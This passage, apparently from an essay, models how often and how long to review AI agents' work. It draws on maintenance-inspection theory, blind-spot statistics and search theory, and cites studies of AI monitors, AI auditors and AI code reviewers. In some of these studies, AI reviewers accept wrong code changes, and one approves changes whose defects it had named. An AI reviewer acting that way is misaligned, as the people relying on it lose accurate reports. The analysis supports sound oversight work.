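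The rule also assumes that a check takes 15 minutes however long the agent has been running. If the reviewer has to read everything the agent has done since the last check, checking less often doesn't reduce the total reading time. Only the fixed part of a check, such as opening the logs and remembering what the task was, then belongs in k. If 5 of the 15 minutes were fixed, the best interval at a 60% miss rate would fall from 3.5 hours to about 2 hours.

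### False alarms and errors that surface unaided

False alarms, by contrast, lengthen the best interval because they add to the average time each check takes. The agent is working properly at most checks, so that time rises from k to about k + αF, where F is the time lost on a false alarm. With the code-review team's figures of 5% and 30 minutes, this adds 1.5 minutes and lengthens the best interval from 3.5 hours to 3.7. With the 26% false-alarm rate of Kaufman and Murali's programmers, the best interval would be 4.4 hours. If each of those false alarms also wasted four hours by stopping the agent, it would be 8 hours, longer than for a perfect reviewer.

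A model of safety equipment shows the same two effects. *Some insights into the effect of maintenance quality for a protection system* (Berrade, Scarf and Cavalcante) models a device whose failure goes unnoticed until someone tests it, using costs from a soft-drink production line. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, raising the miss rate from zero to 60% shortened the best interval between tests from 687 time units to 449 and nearly doubled the cost. At a miss rate of 20%, raising the false-alarm rate from 20% to 60% lengthened the best interval from 606 units to 847.

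The same paper proves that, if the number of inspections before a planned replacement is fixed, there can be a miss rate above which the best interval is infinite, meaning the owner should never inspect. The square-root rule has no such limit because it assumes harm builds up forever if nobody checks. In practice, customer complaints or the end of the task would limit the harm.

Suppose an undetected error comes to light without any check after another 10 hours on average, however long it has already lasted. If checks are far apart, each one has about a 10% chance of coming while an error is live. Catching that error prevents an average of 600 more minutes of harm, so a check by a reviewer who misses a fraction β of errors prevents about 60(1 − β) minutes of harm on average. That exceeds the 15 minutes the check takes only if β is below 75%. Checks closer together each prevent even less harm,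 because an earlier one may already have found the error. A reviewer who misses more than 75% of errors therefore isn't worth using at any interval.

At a 60% miss rate, checking would still save the team time, but less than half a minute per hour compared with never checking, and the best interval would be about 12 hours instead of 3.5. Before setting a schedule, a team should therefore find out how long errors last when nobody is looking for them. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections*, a short early letter in operations research, gives a rule for deciding whether to inspect at all, based on the penalty costs and the chance of finding an existing failure.

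### Check intervals for coding agents

Few experiments have varied how often someone checks an agent. In one that did, the checker was another AI system. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) first ran a coding agent unsupervised on 300 software-repair tasks in *Cadence*, and it solved 145. They then repeated the tasks while a more capable model read the agent's recent steps at regular intervals and gave it advice.

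Of the 155 tasks the agent had failed alone, it solved 37 with a check every 3 steps and 22 with a check every 15. Frequent checks clearly helped runs that were going wrong, although some of the benefit may have come from advice that went beyond pointing out errors. They also raised the average number of tokens (the chunks of text that language models read and write) that the system processed on these tasks, from 490,000 at the longest interval to 700,000 at the shortest.

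At each interval, the agent also failed up to 17 of the 145 tasks that it had solved alone. Interruptions could have caused some of these failures, but agents often succeed on one run and fail on the next, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. Maintenance models allow for inspections that do damage. Leung notes that studies from 1960 and 1962 considered whether inspection might put extra stress on a machine, and *A delay time model with imperfect and failure-inducing inspections* (Flage, 2014) gives each inspection a fixed chance of causing a failure.

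Wang and colleagues conclude that no single interval suits every run. Their monitor lengthens the interval when the agent seems to be on track and returns to the shortest one after a serious problem. One agent solved 76 more of the 300 tasks with this monitor than it did unsupervised, and another solved 47 more. The monitor also outperformed the others in the comparison.

The square-root rule supports lengthening the interval after clean checks, because a run with a lower error rate can go longer between checks. But this depends on the checks being accurate. If the reviewer misses 60% of errors, a live error has a 22% chance of going unnoticed in three checks in a row. The schedule would then lengthen the interval while the error was still doing harm. A team with a high miss rate should lengthen the interval more slowly, or base it on something other than the reviewer's verdict, such as how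 unfamiliar the task is.

### Harm that becomes final

Other errors do little damage if someone finds them in time and a fixed amount if nobody does. Suppose an agent tidies a company's file storage, and the system keeps deleted files for eight hours before erasing them permanently. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, a reviewer who notices within this eight-hour damage window can restore the folder with almost no effort. After that, someone has to spend 20 hours (1,200 minutes) recreating it.

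At one such error per 100 hours, an eight-hour window contains 0.08 errors on average. The expected loss per window without any checks is 0.08 × 1,200, or 96 minutes. With one check every eight hours, each error gets one check before the loss becomes final, and with one every four hours it gets two. The second check helps only if the reviewer missed the error at the first and catches it now. More generally, a reviewer reaches the nth check with the error still undetected with probability β^(n−1), so

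value of nth check = β^(n−1) × (1 − β) × expected loss per window

The team should add checks until the next one would save less than the 15 minutes it takes. The table leaves out false alarms for now, and its last column adds the time spent on checks to the remaining loss.

| Miss rate | Value of 1st check (minutes) | Value of 2nd | Value of 3rd | Best number of checks | Total cost per window (minutes) |
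|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.4 | 8.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 30% | 67.2 | 20.2 | 6.0 | 2 | 38.6 |
| 60% | 38.4 | 23.0 | 13.8 | 2 | 64.6 |
| 80% | 19.2 | 15.4 | 12.3 | 2 | 91.4 |
| 90% | 9.6 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 0 | 96.0 |

As reviewers miss more errors, the best frequency of checks first rises and then falls. A reviewer who misses 10% of errors leaves very little for a second check to find. One who misses 60% leaves plenty and still catches enough to justify checking again. At 90%, even the first check isn't worthwhile. If β is the fraction of errors a reviewer misses, the second check catches β(1 − β) of the original errors, so it is most valuable when the reviewer misses half of them.

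A seeding result could therefore mislead a team that has only a rule of thumb about bad reviewers. A team that learns its miss rate is 60% instead of 10% has reason to double the number of checks, but at 90% it has reason to stop checking. Sahraoui, Nahal and Chateauneuf found a relationship like the one at the high miss rates in this table in *Optimal Inspection Planning for Corroded Pipelines Considering Repair Decision Error*. In their model of a gas pipeline, better inspection shortened the best interval, so it was worth sending good inspectors more often.

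The turning point depends on the stakes. If the expected loss per window were ten times higher, at 960 minutes, the best number of checks would rise with the miss rate, from 2 at 10% to 7 at 60% and 18 at 90%. But 18 checks would take four and a half hours of every eight, and 15% of the errors would still get through. The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent, so that the eighteenth look at an error is as likely to catch it as the first.

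Averaging a fractional number of checks per window never costs less than using the best whole number. With a check every six hours and an eight-hour window, two-thirds of errors would get one check within the window and one-third would get two, so the cost would be a third of the way from the one-check cost to the two-check cost. A team that can't estimate D precisely should allow for the shorter end of its range. If it checks every four hours to get two checks in an eight-hour window, but the window is really three hours, a quarter of the errors will get no check within the window.

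Making the window longer can be better than checking more often. If the storage system kept deleted files for 16 hours, checks every four hours would give the reviewer four chances to catch an error instead of two. The share of errors that become final would fall from 36% to 13%, with no extra reviewing. Delaying outgoing messages and keeping backups longer work the same way, although they may have their own drawbacks.

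Checking an agent at fixed intervals, however short, protects poorly against actions that take effect immediately. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a checkpoint after a payment, a delivered message or a changed record comes too late. For those actions, the team has to hold the agent's work until someone has reviewed it, and the break-even rule for finished items then applies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

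### Railway switches and unnecessary repairs

These calculations have treated a false alarm as wasted time, but it can do more damage if people respond by replacing or redoing something that was working. Berrade, Scarf and colleagues studied this problem in *Imperfect inspection and replacement of a system with a defective state*, using records from a railway with 30 trains. Each train has 16 contactors, the switches that control power to its motors. Maintenance staff had been checking these every 25 days of service and repairing any that looked overheated.

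In the model, a contactor works normally, then becomes defective, then fails. Inspectors can catch the defect, but they can also miss it or flag a good contactor. Maintenance staff replace every contactor the inspectors flag and replace the rest at a planned age. An inspection costs a tenth as much as a replacement. The researchers looked for the inspection interval and planned replacement age that together had the lowest long-run cost.

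When a contactor's failure costs ten times as much as its replacement, the cheapest policy with perfect inspection is nine checks at 42-day intervals, the last at the planned replacement on day 378. If inspectors miss 20% of defects and flag 20% of good contactors, the cheapest policy is to replace every contactor after 137 days, with no earlier check, and the lowest achievable cost rises by about 13%. Inspecting every 30 days instead of 42 to compensate for the errors would therefore be a mistake, and Berrade and colleagues warn that this natural response can be "counter-productive".

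This result depends heavily on the rule that staff replace everything the inspectors flag. When each check has a 20% chance of producing a false alarm, a good contactor has only a 17% chance of getting through eight checks without one. Under the nine-check policy, staff would therefore replace most contactors that stayed good early and unnecessarily. The model assumes that 13% of replacements are weak, with a typical life of about 150 days before a defect appears instead of 600, so a false alarm can lead staff to replace a strong contactor with a weak one. If every replacement is strong, false alarms raise costs but may improve reliability, because staff replace contactors sooner.

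The delay between defect and failure also matters, but the researchers had very little information about its length and chose an average of 40 days "arbitrarily". With the same inspection errors and a failure costing as much as five replacements, they found that it was best to make no check before the planned replacement if the delay was 10 days, and to make one if it was 40 or 100 days. Some of the 392 recorded defects may also have been false alarms.

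The reversal disappears at some failure costs. When a failure costs as much as five replacements, the best policy has one check before the planned replacement with or without inspection errors, and the errors only lengthen the interval from 176 to 181 days. When a failure costs as much as two replacements, the best policy has no check before the planned replacement, even with perfect inspectors. The study therefore shows that more inspection can be the wrong response to inspection errors, but not that it usually is.

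Planned replacement also gives the railway some protection that doesn't depend on inspectors. Cavalcante, Scarf and Berrade, in *Imperfect Inspection of a System With Unrevealed Failure*, isolated its effect in a model of a safety valve. A higher miss rate shortened the best interval between inspections when inspection was used alone, as in the square-root rule, but lengthened it and brought replacement forward when planned replacement was available. Restarting an agent from a saved state that the team knows to be sound might give similar protection, provided that the restart removes the error.

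The closest counterpart to a weak contactor in AI work is a false alarm whose rework adds a new defect. A reviewer flags a correct calculation, the agent rewrites it, and the new version is wrong. Suppose the file-storage agent's reviewer misses 90% of errors and flags 26% of sound work, and one unnecessary rework in ten introduces an error as serious as the original kind. Without checks, about 8 errors become final per 100 windows. One check per window raises that to between 9 and 10, and six checks raise it to about 12. Beyond six checks, the number starts to fall because the extra checks catch more of the new errors.

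Few reviewers are likely to be that bad. With a 60% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, one check per window would lower the number from 8 to about 5, even if rework carried the same risk. The danger is also smaller when harm grows steadily, because more frequent checks create more rework errors but find each one sooner, and the two effects cancel out. The danger is greatest when a reviewer rarely notices real errors, often objects to sound work and can order changes without anyone confirming the problem.

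Confirming each flag before the agent changes anything removes most of this risk. *Maintenance scheduling of a protection system subject to imperfect inspection and replacement* (Berrade, Cavalcante and Scarf) compares two ways of handling a suspected fault in a safety device on a drinks-carton machine. If the drinks company calls out the machine's manufacturer, technicians first check whether the device has failed, so a false alarm costs money but leaves a good device in place. If the company's own staff replace the device straight away, they may replace a good one with a poor one. The code-review team would spend its 30 minutes per false alarm on a check like the technicians'.

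Waiting for a second check to raise the same flag before investigating uses up the damage window. With two checks in the window and a 60% miss rate, acting on a flag from either check stops 64% of errors, while waiting for both to flag the error stops only 16%. In the valve model, waiting for a second positive inspection raised costs by 39% to 44%, depending on the delay time. Cavalcante and colleagues assumed no false alarms there, which removes the main reason to wait, so the cost increase would be smaller with a reviewer who raises many false alarms.

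## What a second look finds

The calculations for running agents rely on misses being independent. That is reasonable if the reviewer missed a defect because they were tired or skipped a line. But a reviewer with a blind spot, such as not knowing that refunds should reduce a total, will approve the same mistake every time.

### The ceiling on repeated looks

Suppose two reviewers each catch 40% of defects on a first look. One misses defects at random, with a 40% chance of catching any remaining defect at each look. The other has a blind spot for half of all defects but catches 80% of the rest. The table shows what share of defects each would catch and how many of the illustrative team's 40 weekly defects would escape.

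| Looks | Caught, random misses | Caught, half in a blind spot | Escapes, random misses | Escapes, half in a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 64% | 48% | 14.4 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 78% | 49.6% | 8.6 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 99% | 50% | 0.2 | 20 |

To see where the ceiling comes from, let b be the share of defects in the blind spot and c the catch rate for the others. After n looks, the reviewer has still missed a fraction (1 − c)^n of the defects they are able to catch. The share they have caught is therefore

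caught after n looks = (1 − b)[1 − (1 − c)^n]

As n grows, (1 − c)^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 1 − b. No review frequency can take it any higher.

A second reading of the 936 changes that passed the first would take the team about 257 hours a week, including false alarms. If misses are random, it would find 9 or 10 more defects, at about 27 hours each. If half of the defects are in a blind spot, it would find about 3, at 80 hours each. The first reading takes about 17 hours per defect. For the file-storage agent, the second check in each eight-hour window would be worth less than 8 minutes instead of 23, so it would no longer justify the 15 minutes it takes.

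### Telling a blind spot from bad luck

An average miss rate can't distinguish these reviewers, because both miss 60%. The team has to show the same defects to the same reviewer twice and count how many they miss both times. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, give the method. Let P1 and P2 be the shares of defects missed on the first and second looks, and P12 the share missed on both. If misses are random, P12 equals P1 × P2. If the reviewer always misses the same defects, P12 equals the smaller of P1 and P2. In between, the share in the blind spot is

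b = (P12 − P1 × P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12)

The reviewer with random misses would miss 36% of defects twice, and the formula gives zero. The reviewer with the blind spot would miss 52% twice, and the formula gives 0.16 / 0.32, or half. With 92 seeded defects, the first reviewer would have about 33 double misses and the second about 48, a large enough difference to distinguish from chance. The second showing should come weeks after the first, so that the reviewer doesn't recognise the defects.

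This test can't use real defects, because nobody learns about the ones that the reviewer misses twice. Suppose a week's changes contain 40 defects, and the reviewer with the blind spot reads the changes twice and finds 16 defects each time, about 13 of them the same. The two readings would find about 19 different defects, and the capture-recapture formula would give an estimated total of 20. The team would wrongly conclude that it had found nearly all of them.

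The blind-spot formula assumes that a reviewer can never catch some defects and is equally likely to catch each of the others. If a reviewer had a 60% chance of catching each of half the defects on any look, and a 20% chance for the other half, the formula would give a 20% blind spot, although the reviewer could eventually catch everything. Its forecast for the total caught after three looks would be close, at 70% against a true figure of 71%, but after six looks it would be 79% against 87%. The estimate is therefore safer as a forecast of the next look or two than as a permanent limit on what the reviewer can catch.

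Li and colleagues tested the method on people searching for a letter T among Ls. When the letters were white on plain grey, misses were almost entirely random. When the background had a texture like a mammogram's and some letters were faint, people missed some targets at random and others repeatedly, and the repeated misses were mostly faint letters. If code review works the same way, a second reading will mostly find obvious defects that were overlooked the first time, and will tend to miss the subtle ones again.

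### The same reviewer again

Factory models of repeated inspection generally assume that misses are random. A 1987 model by Jaraiedi, Kochhar and Jaisingh, which allows for both misses and false alarms, gives the minimum number of full inspections needed to reach a quality goal. For the illustrative team, reading every change once can't reduce defective changes to 2% of output. A second reading would reduce them to about 1.4% if misses were random, but no number of readings would get them below 2% if half of the defects were in a blind spot that every reading misses.

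A later model, in *Multi-Class Decision Procedures for the Inspection Operation* (Jaraiedi, Segall and Rajamohan, 1998), shows how much can depend on this assumption. Inspectors say whether they are sure of each verdict, and in the strictest procedure only items they are sure are good go on to the next inspection. In the paper's example, 10% of items are defective and each inspection wrongly passes 4% of those. The share of defective items among those accepted falls from 0.54% after one inspection to 0.0013% after three. But if one defect in a hundred were of a kind that every inspection misses, the final figure would be about 0.2%, roughly 150 times higher. Even when misses are random, repeated inspection loses many good items. Each inspection rejects 18% of the good items that reach it, so only 55% survive all three.

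AI reviewers can reread the same work many times, which makes the pattern easier to measure. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had an AI auditor read 110 defective Python functions that had passed their visible tests. One reading caught 10.7% of them, and eight readings together caught 30%. If the misses had been independent from one reading to the next, eight readings would have caught about 60%. The eighth reading still added almost two percentage points, so Dong found diminishing returns but no fixed ceiling. The eight readings together flagged 16% of correct functions.

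Rereading in the same session may be worse than starting afresh. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), an AI model reviewing its own work found 28% of planted errors on a first pass and 23% on a second pass in the same session, and a larger share of its findings were false on the second pass. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark of code review over several rounds, also reports that some AI reviewers stop tracking a defect before anyone has fixed it.

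A second look is more useful if the reviewer does something different. Li and colleagues tried guiding people's attention with a moving dot or square, and neither reduced misses. Outlining every letter did reduce repeated misses, although people took longer. The same paper describes earlier work in which only a full checklist, with an explicit answer for each type of target, reduced misses of broadly defined targets. A code review checklist could similarly require an answer for every boundary condition or permission check. But searching for letters is much simpler than reading code, and a checklist won't help with kinds of defects that nobody thought to list.

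### A different person

How much a second reviewer adds depends on how much their blind spot overlaps with the first reviewer's. Suppose two reviewers each have a blind spot containing half of all defects, catch 80% of the rest, and read everything once. The results are as follows.

| Defects in both blind spots | Caught by one reading each | Ceiling with unlimited readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 100% |
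| 25% | 64% | 75% |
| 40% | 54% | 60% |
| 50% | 48% | 50% |

If two readers miss defects at random, their overlap is 25% and together they catch 64%. If their blind spots are identical, the second person adds no more than the first would by reading again. A team should therefore choose a second reader for which defects they notice as well as how many. Someone who catches only 20% of defects, all in the first reader's blind spot, raises the total from 40% to 60%, while someone who catches 40% but shares the first reader's blind spot raises it to 48%.

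People may also work less carefully when they know that someone else is checking. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports an experiment in which people watched an automated system for failures. Those who worked with a partner and didn't expect individual feedback each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person alone. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, each monitored about as well as a solo worker, and pairs did better than individuals.

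If the illustrative reviewers became a quarter less effective in the same way, two whose misses are random would catch 51% of defects instead of 64%. Two who share a blind spot covering half of all defects would catch 42%, barely more than the 40% that one careful reviewer catches alone. In the theoretical paper *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) argues that adding redundant workers can make a system less reliable, because each relies on the others.

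A second reviewer is at particular risk of missing defects when the first seems reliable. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked. The robot's marks were right for three-quarters of the session, then it missed five defects. People working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, and people working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered almost all of each image, so the most likely explanation is that people working after the robot looked less attentively. A log showing that the second reviewer opened every file wouldn't show how attentively they read.

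The paper also describes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked chemical products one after the other. People in the second position checked less often as they saw that their partner made almost no errors, and missed more as a result. Neither experiment shows whether the first checker relaxes when someone else will follow, but the experiment with partners working in parallel suggests it could happen.

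The team can reduce the problem by showing each reader their own results on seeded defects and hiding the first verdict from the second reader. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to identify misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together.

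A second reviewer who can't see the first reviewer's verdict can still miss a defect if both look at the same incomplete evidence. Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) discusses a hospital case in which a nurse scanned two vials correctly, but the drugs were swapped after she had drawn them up. A colleague co-signed without catching the swap because the remaining checks relied on a label instead of the drug itself. Two people who read an AI agent's summary without opening the files it changed have the same problem.

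### A different method

Running the code or checking a claim against its source can catch defects that nobody would notice by reading. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a test with two back-to-back classes would have exposed the error most people missed every time it was run. For the illustrative reviewer with the blind spot, a third reading would catch less than one extra defect a week, while a test that exposed a quarter of the blind-spot defects would catch five a week.

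Each method has its own blind spots. Dong tested an automatic check that traced the numbers in scientific reports back to their results files and run logs. It flagged all 49 cases in which the report, results files and logs disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same wrong result. Running the check more often would not have caught those 25, but the AI auditor flagged 23 of them.

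In another of Dong's tests, a program checked datasets against rules from their documentation, and the AI auditor read the same data. The program flagged 92 of 140 faulty items and the auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, close to the total of about 114 expected if their misses were independent. Repeated readings by one AI auditor had reached only half of the figure expected under independence.

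Reviewers miss some defects because they lack information. Dong had two AI raters look at the 57 defective functions that no AI auditor in the first three groups had flagged. The raters judged that in 44 of them, the written specification didn't settle what the code should do. This judgment was made after the results were in and is only suggestive, but if it is right, a clearer specification would help more than another reader.

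### An AI reviewer

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer from the same model family as the AI author is likely to share its blind spots. If the reviewer also has no specification to check the code against, the chance that both miss a defect approaches the chance that a single one does. A different model could do better. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 64 of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model together found 85.

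The second model may simply have been a better reviewer, because two reviews by that model alone did almost as well as the mixed pair. The result also depends on an automated matching method that Song didn't audit by hand. Still, 65 errors got past both models in the mixed pair, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent.

The gap can be much larger. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a particular project. No automatic test can show whether such an instruction is necessary or up to date, so review is the main safeguard. From 446 proposed changes to these files, they collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised and other people had checked. They then had three AI review products, each with access to the whole project, review the same changes.

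OpenCode found 75 of the human concerns, Claude Code 62 and Codex 25. Together they found 132, or 6.9%. Only 3 concerns turned up in all three sets of reviews, so the products mostly found different things. All three missed the other 1,780 concerns, and in 347 of the 446 changes they found none. The small overlap in their findings does not by itself show that the products made up for one another's misses.

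Correlated misses explain only a small part of the gap because the catch rates are so low. Three reviewers with the same individual catch rates and independent misses would have found only about 158 concerns. But the products seem to share a blind spot in particular categories. Together they found 1 of the 146 complaints that an instruction was trivial or useless. At their overall rate, they would have found about 10. They found none of the 38 complaints about files or practices that had never existed in the project.

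The benchmark counts only concerns that people raised, so it can't show what AI reviewers found that people missed. It also gives credit only when an AI reviewer raises the same concern in the same direction. AI reviewers do better on ordinary code. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which single tools found 20% to 32% of issues and four tools together found 41.5%. Four tools that each found at least 20% would have found at least 59% together if their misses had been independent.

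An AI reviewer is most useful when it catches different things from the human reader. In the projects that Yang and colleagues studied, AI comments were much more often about formatting and broken references than people's comments, which were more often about missing or false content. People and AI systems both reviewed 139 of the changes with AI-written instructions, and in 109 of them a person raised at least one concern that the AI had missed. These findings support adding AI review, but give little reason to let it replace the human reader for this kind of work.

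### Combining the verdicts

With two or more reviewers, the team needs a rule for when to send an item back. If one flag is enough, n reviewers with independent errors miss a defect with probability β^n and flag a sound item with probability 1 − (1 − α)^n. The table shows how many of 40 weekly defects three of the illustrative reviewers catch under each of three rules, first with random misses and then with half of the defects in a blind spot that all three share. False alarms are independent in both cases.

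| Rule for sending a change back | Caught, random misses | Caught, shared blind spot | Sound changes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flags it, no others read it | 16 | 16 | 48 |
| Any of three flags it | 31 | 20 | 137 |
| At least two of three flag it | 14 | 18 | 7 |
| All three flag it | 3 | 10 | Fewer than 1 |

Rejecting on any flag catches the most defects, but it nearly triples the false alarms. The shared blind spot removes most of the extra detections but none of the extra false alarms. In Dong's results, twenty AI readings pooled across three groups of models caught 48% of defective functions and flagged 36% of correct ones. Each week at those rates, the illustrative team would catch about 19 defects and investigate about 346 sound changes.

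Majority voting doesn't reliably reduce misses or false alarms. It reduces misses only for defects that each reviewer catches more than half the time, which is why it helps in one column of the table and hurts in the other. It reduces false alarms only if reviewers flag different sound changes. If all three flagged the same 48 sound changes, a majority vote would keep all 48 false alarms. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreed that a nonexistent security flaw was real.

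"Consensus" can mean either of two opposite rules. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents can replace human reviewers, recommends that several agents agree before a change goes through, so one objection stops it. A team that requires agreement before *rejecting* a change would be following the rule in the bottom row of the table and would miss most defects, whether or not there is a blind spot.

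The team also has to decide what counts as a flag. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one AI model approved 28 wrong code changes, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. It may have thought the issue was outside the task. Another review might not change such a verdict, but a rule that every specific concern be investigated would have caught those 16, probably with more false alarms.

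When a missed defect does much more harm than a false alarm, it makes sense to investigate every flag but confirm the problem before changing the work. *Refute-or-Promote* uses a practical test as its final step for this reason.

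## Dividing review hours between more items and longer reviews

Instead of adding a second reader, a team could use the same hours to give the first reader more time or to review changes that nobody has opened. To compare these options, the team needs to know how quickly the catch rate rises with review time. Search theory has a formula for this, which B. O. Koopman worked out in the 1940s for the US Navy's searches for ships at sea.

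### The search-time law

If an item has a defect, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

catch rate = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where e is about 2.718 and κ is the mean time needed to find a defect. The formula assumes that every minute of looking has the same chance of success, however many minutes have already failed. *Comparison of Innovative Strategies for the Coverage Problem* (2025) derives it by repeatedly multiplying the chance that the target has gone undetected so far by the chance that it stays undetected a moment longer. Koopman (1956), in *II. Target Detection*, justified the assumption for visual searches by treating separate glimpses as essentially independent trials.

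If κ is 20 minutes, a 10-minute review catches 39% of defects, a 20-minute review catches 63% and a 40-minute review catches 86%. Cooper, Frost and Robe (2003) explain to rescue planners in *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory* that doubling the effort doesn't double the chance of detection, and that one long search does as well as several short ones with the same total effort.

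The law fits a reviewer who searches the item at random. A reviewer who worked through it in order and missed nothing they looked at would catch 50% of defects in 10 minutes and all of them in 20. Cooper and colleagues quote Koopman's observation that real searches fall between these extremes.

Reviewers also have to understand an item before they can look for defects in it. If that takes the illustrative reviewer 5 of the 15 minutes, the other 10 minutes are enough to catch 39% of defects at a κ of 20, nearly the team's 40%.

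### The best length of look

Let u be the set-up time, the minutes a reviewer needs to understand an item. When there are more items than the team has time to read, the best look is the one that catches the most defects per minute, counting the set-up. That means making (1 − e^(−V/κ)) / (u + V) as large as possible, which happens when

e^(V/κ) = 1 + (u + V)/κ

A spreadsheet can find the best review length by trial and error. At that length, one more minute on the current item is worth as much as the average minute of reviewing. Biologists use the same rule, called the marginal value theorem, to predict when an animal should leave a patch of food, with travel time between patches taking the place of set-up time. *Foraging as sampling without replacement* reports that people searching for targets can behave optimally by this standard, though perhaps not in every case.

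The table shows how many defects the illustrative team would find in 100 hours of reviewing, with κ at 20 minutes.

| Minutes of looking | Catch rate | Defects found, 5-minute set-up | Defects found, 20-minute set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 39% | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 13 | 48% | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| 23 | 68% | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 86% | 4.6 | 3.5 |

With 5 minutes of set-up per item, a look of about 12.7 minutes catches the most defects per hour, but a 10-minute look catches only about 1% fewer. With 20 minutes of set-up, the best look lasts about 23 minutes and catches about a fifth more defects per hour than a 10-minute look. The defect rate doesn't affect the best length, because halving the rate halves every count in the table.

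If set-up takes 5 minutes per change, the team would need 294 hours to review all 1,000 changes at the best length. A team with more time than that should lengthen every review, since it has no more changes to add. With only 250 hours, it could review 850 changes at the best length or all 1,000 for 10 minutes each plus set-up, and catch about 16 defects either way. Reviewing half of the changes for 30 minutes each, including set-up, would catch only about 14, because doubling the total time per change raises the catch rate only to 71%.

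Review length matters more when some changes are riskier than others. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes the standard solution, which is to put each additional unit of effort where it brings the highest return until the returns are equal. In the earlier example, 12% of the 200 changes to payments and permissions were defective, compared with 2% of the other 800. To catch the most defects in 250 hours, the reviewers should look at each risky change for about 48 minutes, then use the remaining hours to look at about 240 of the others for 13 minutes each. They would catch about 24 of the 40 defects instead of 16. The estimate of 24 is probably optimistic because it assumes that a 48-minute look catches 91% of the defects in the risky changes.

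### Where the law breaks down

The law implies that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find every defect, so it fails for defects in a blind spot. Suppose a team measures a catch rate of 39% after 10 minutes of review. κ might be 20 minutes with no blind spot, or about 6.5 minutes with a blind spot covering half of all defects. Another 10 minutes would raise the catch rate to 63% in the first case but only to 48% in the second. The best review length is about 13 minutes in the first case and 7 in the second. The team can tell the cases apart by giving reviewers two different time limits and planting about 200 defects under each. It can't use the times that reviewers happen to take, because reviewers who find defects spend some of their extra time repairing them.

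More time may not help if the reviewer has already looked directly at the defect. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, radiologists look directly at many abnormalities that they never report.

AI reviewers have shown a similar limit. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* tested three Claude models on 90 code changes at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering. All the changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong. The largest model accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, with less than two percentage points of that drop coming between medium and high. No model at any setting accepted fewer than 45%. Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 changes the original request may not have required what the failing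 test checked.

The law also fails for defects that no quick look can find. Suppose a reviewer must trace how a change affects several other files before a defect becomes visible. If the tracing takes 15 minutes on top of the 5-minute set-up, a reviewer who looks for only 10 minutes finds nothing. The tracing acts as extra set-up, so the best plan is to trace for 15 minutes and then look for another 23. In 250 hours, the illustrative team could skim all 1,000 changes and catch none of these defects, or trace and review about 350 changes and catch about 24% of the defects.

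A mixture of quick and slow defects can also favour fewer, longer reviews. If 20 of the team's 40 weekly defects needed the tracing, skimming everything would catch about 8 and reading 350 changes properly would catch about 11. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) noted that the exponential law seemed fairly realistic in many military applications but had definite drawbacks in others. The paper gives a way to divide effort under any detection curve.

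Reviewers can also miss defects when an item has several, because people tend to stop looking once they have found one. In the experiment with radiologists in *Satisfaction of search*, participants who missed a scene's only target searched for about 32 seconds on average. When a scene had two targets and they found only the easier one, they stopped after about 21 seconds, including the time they took to report it. A code reviewer who spots an obvious fault early should therefore finish the planned review before sending the change back.

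### How long a look is worth paying for

When the number of review hours is fixed, the team should aim to catch the most defects per hour. If it can choose its hours, it should keep looking at an item only while another minute of review saves more than a minute of later work. *Counting the Bandages*, an October 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Solomon Lijo, works out what this implies as AI systems improve.

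After V minutes without a find, the share of items with an undetected defect has fallen from p to p × e^(−V/κ). If catching a defect saves L minutes, another minute of looking saves that share multiplied by L/κ. The reviewer should stop when this product falls to 1, which gives

best look = κ × ln(pL/κ)

escaped share = κ/L

The defect rate p appears in the first formula but not in the second. A reviewer who knows the true rate and stops at the right time therefore lets through the same share of defective items whether the AI system is poor or fairly good. A better system only lets the reviewer stop sooner. Quality improves once p falls below κ/L, where checking is no longer worthwhile and every remaining defect gets through.

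The model does not include set-up time. Adding 5 minutes of set-up makes fewer items worth opening but does not change the best review length for those that still are. The results below use κ = 20 minutes and L = 600.

| Defect rate before review | Best look (minutes) | Escaped share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 22 | 3.3% |
| 7% | 15 | 3.3% |
| 6% | No review | 6% |
| 4% | No review | 4% |
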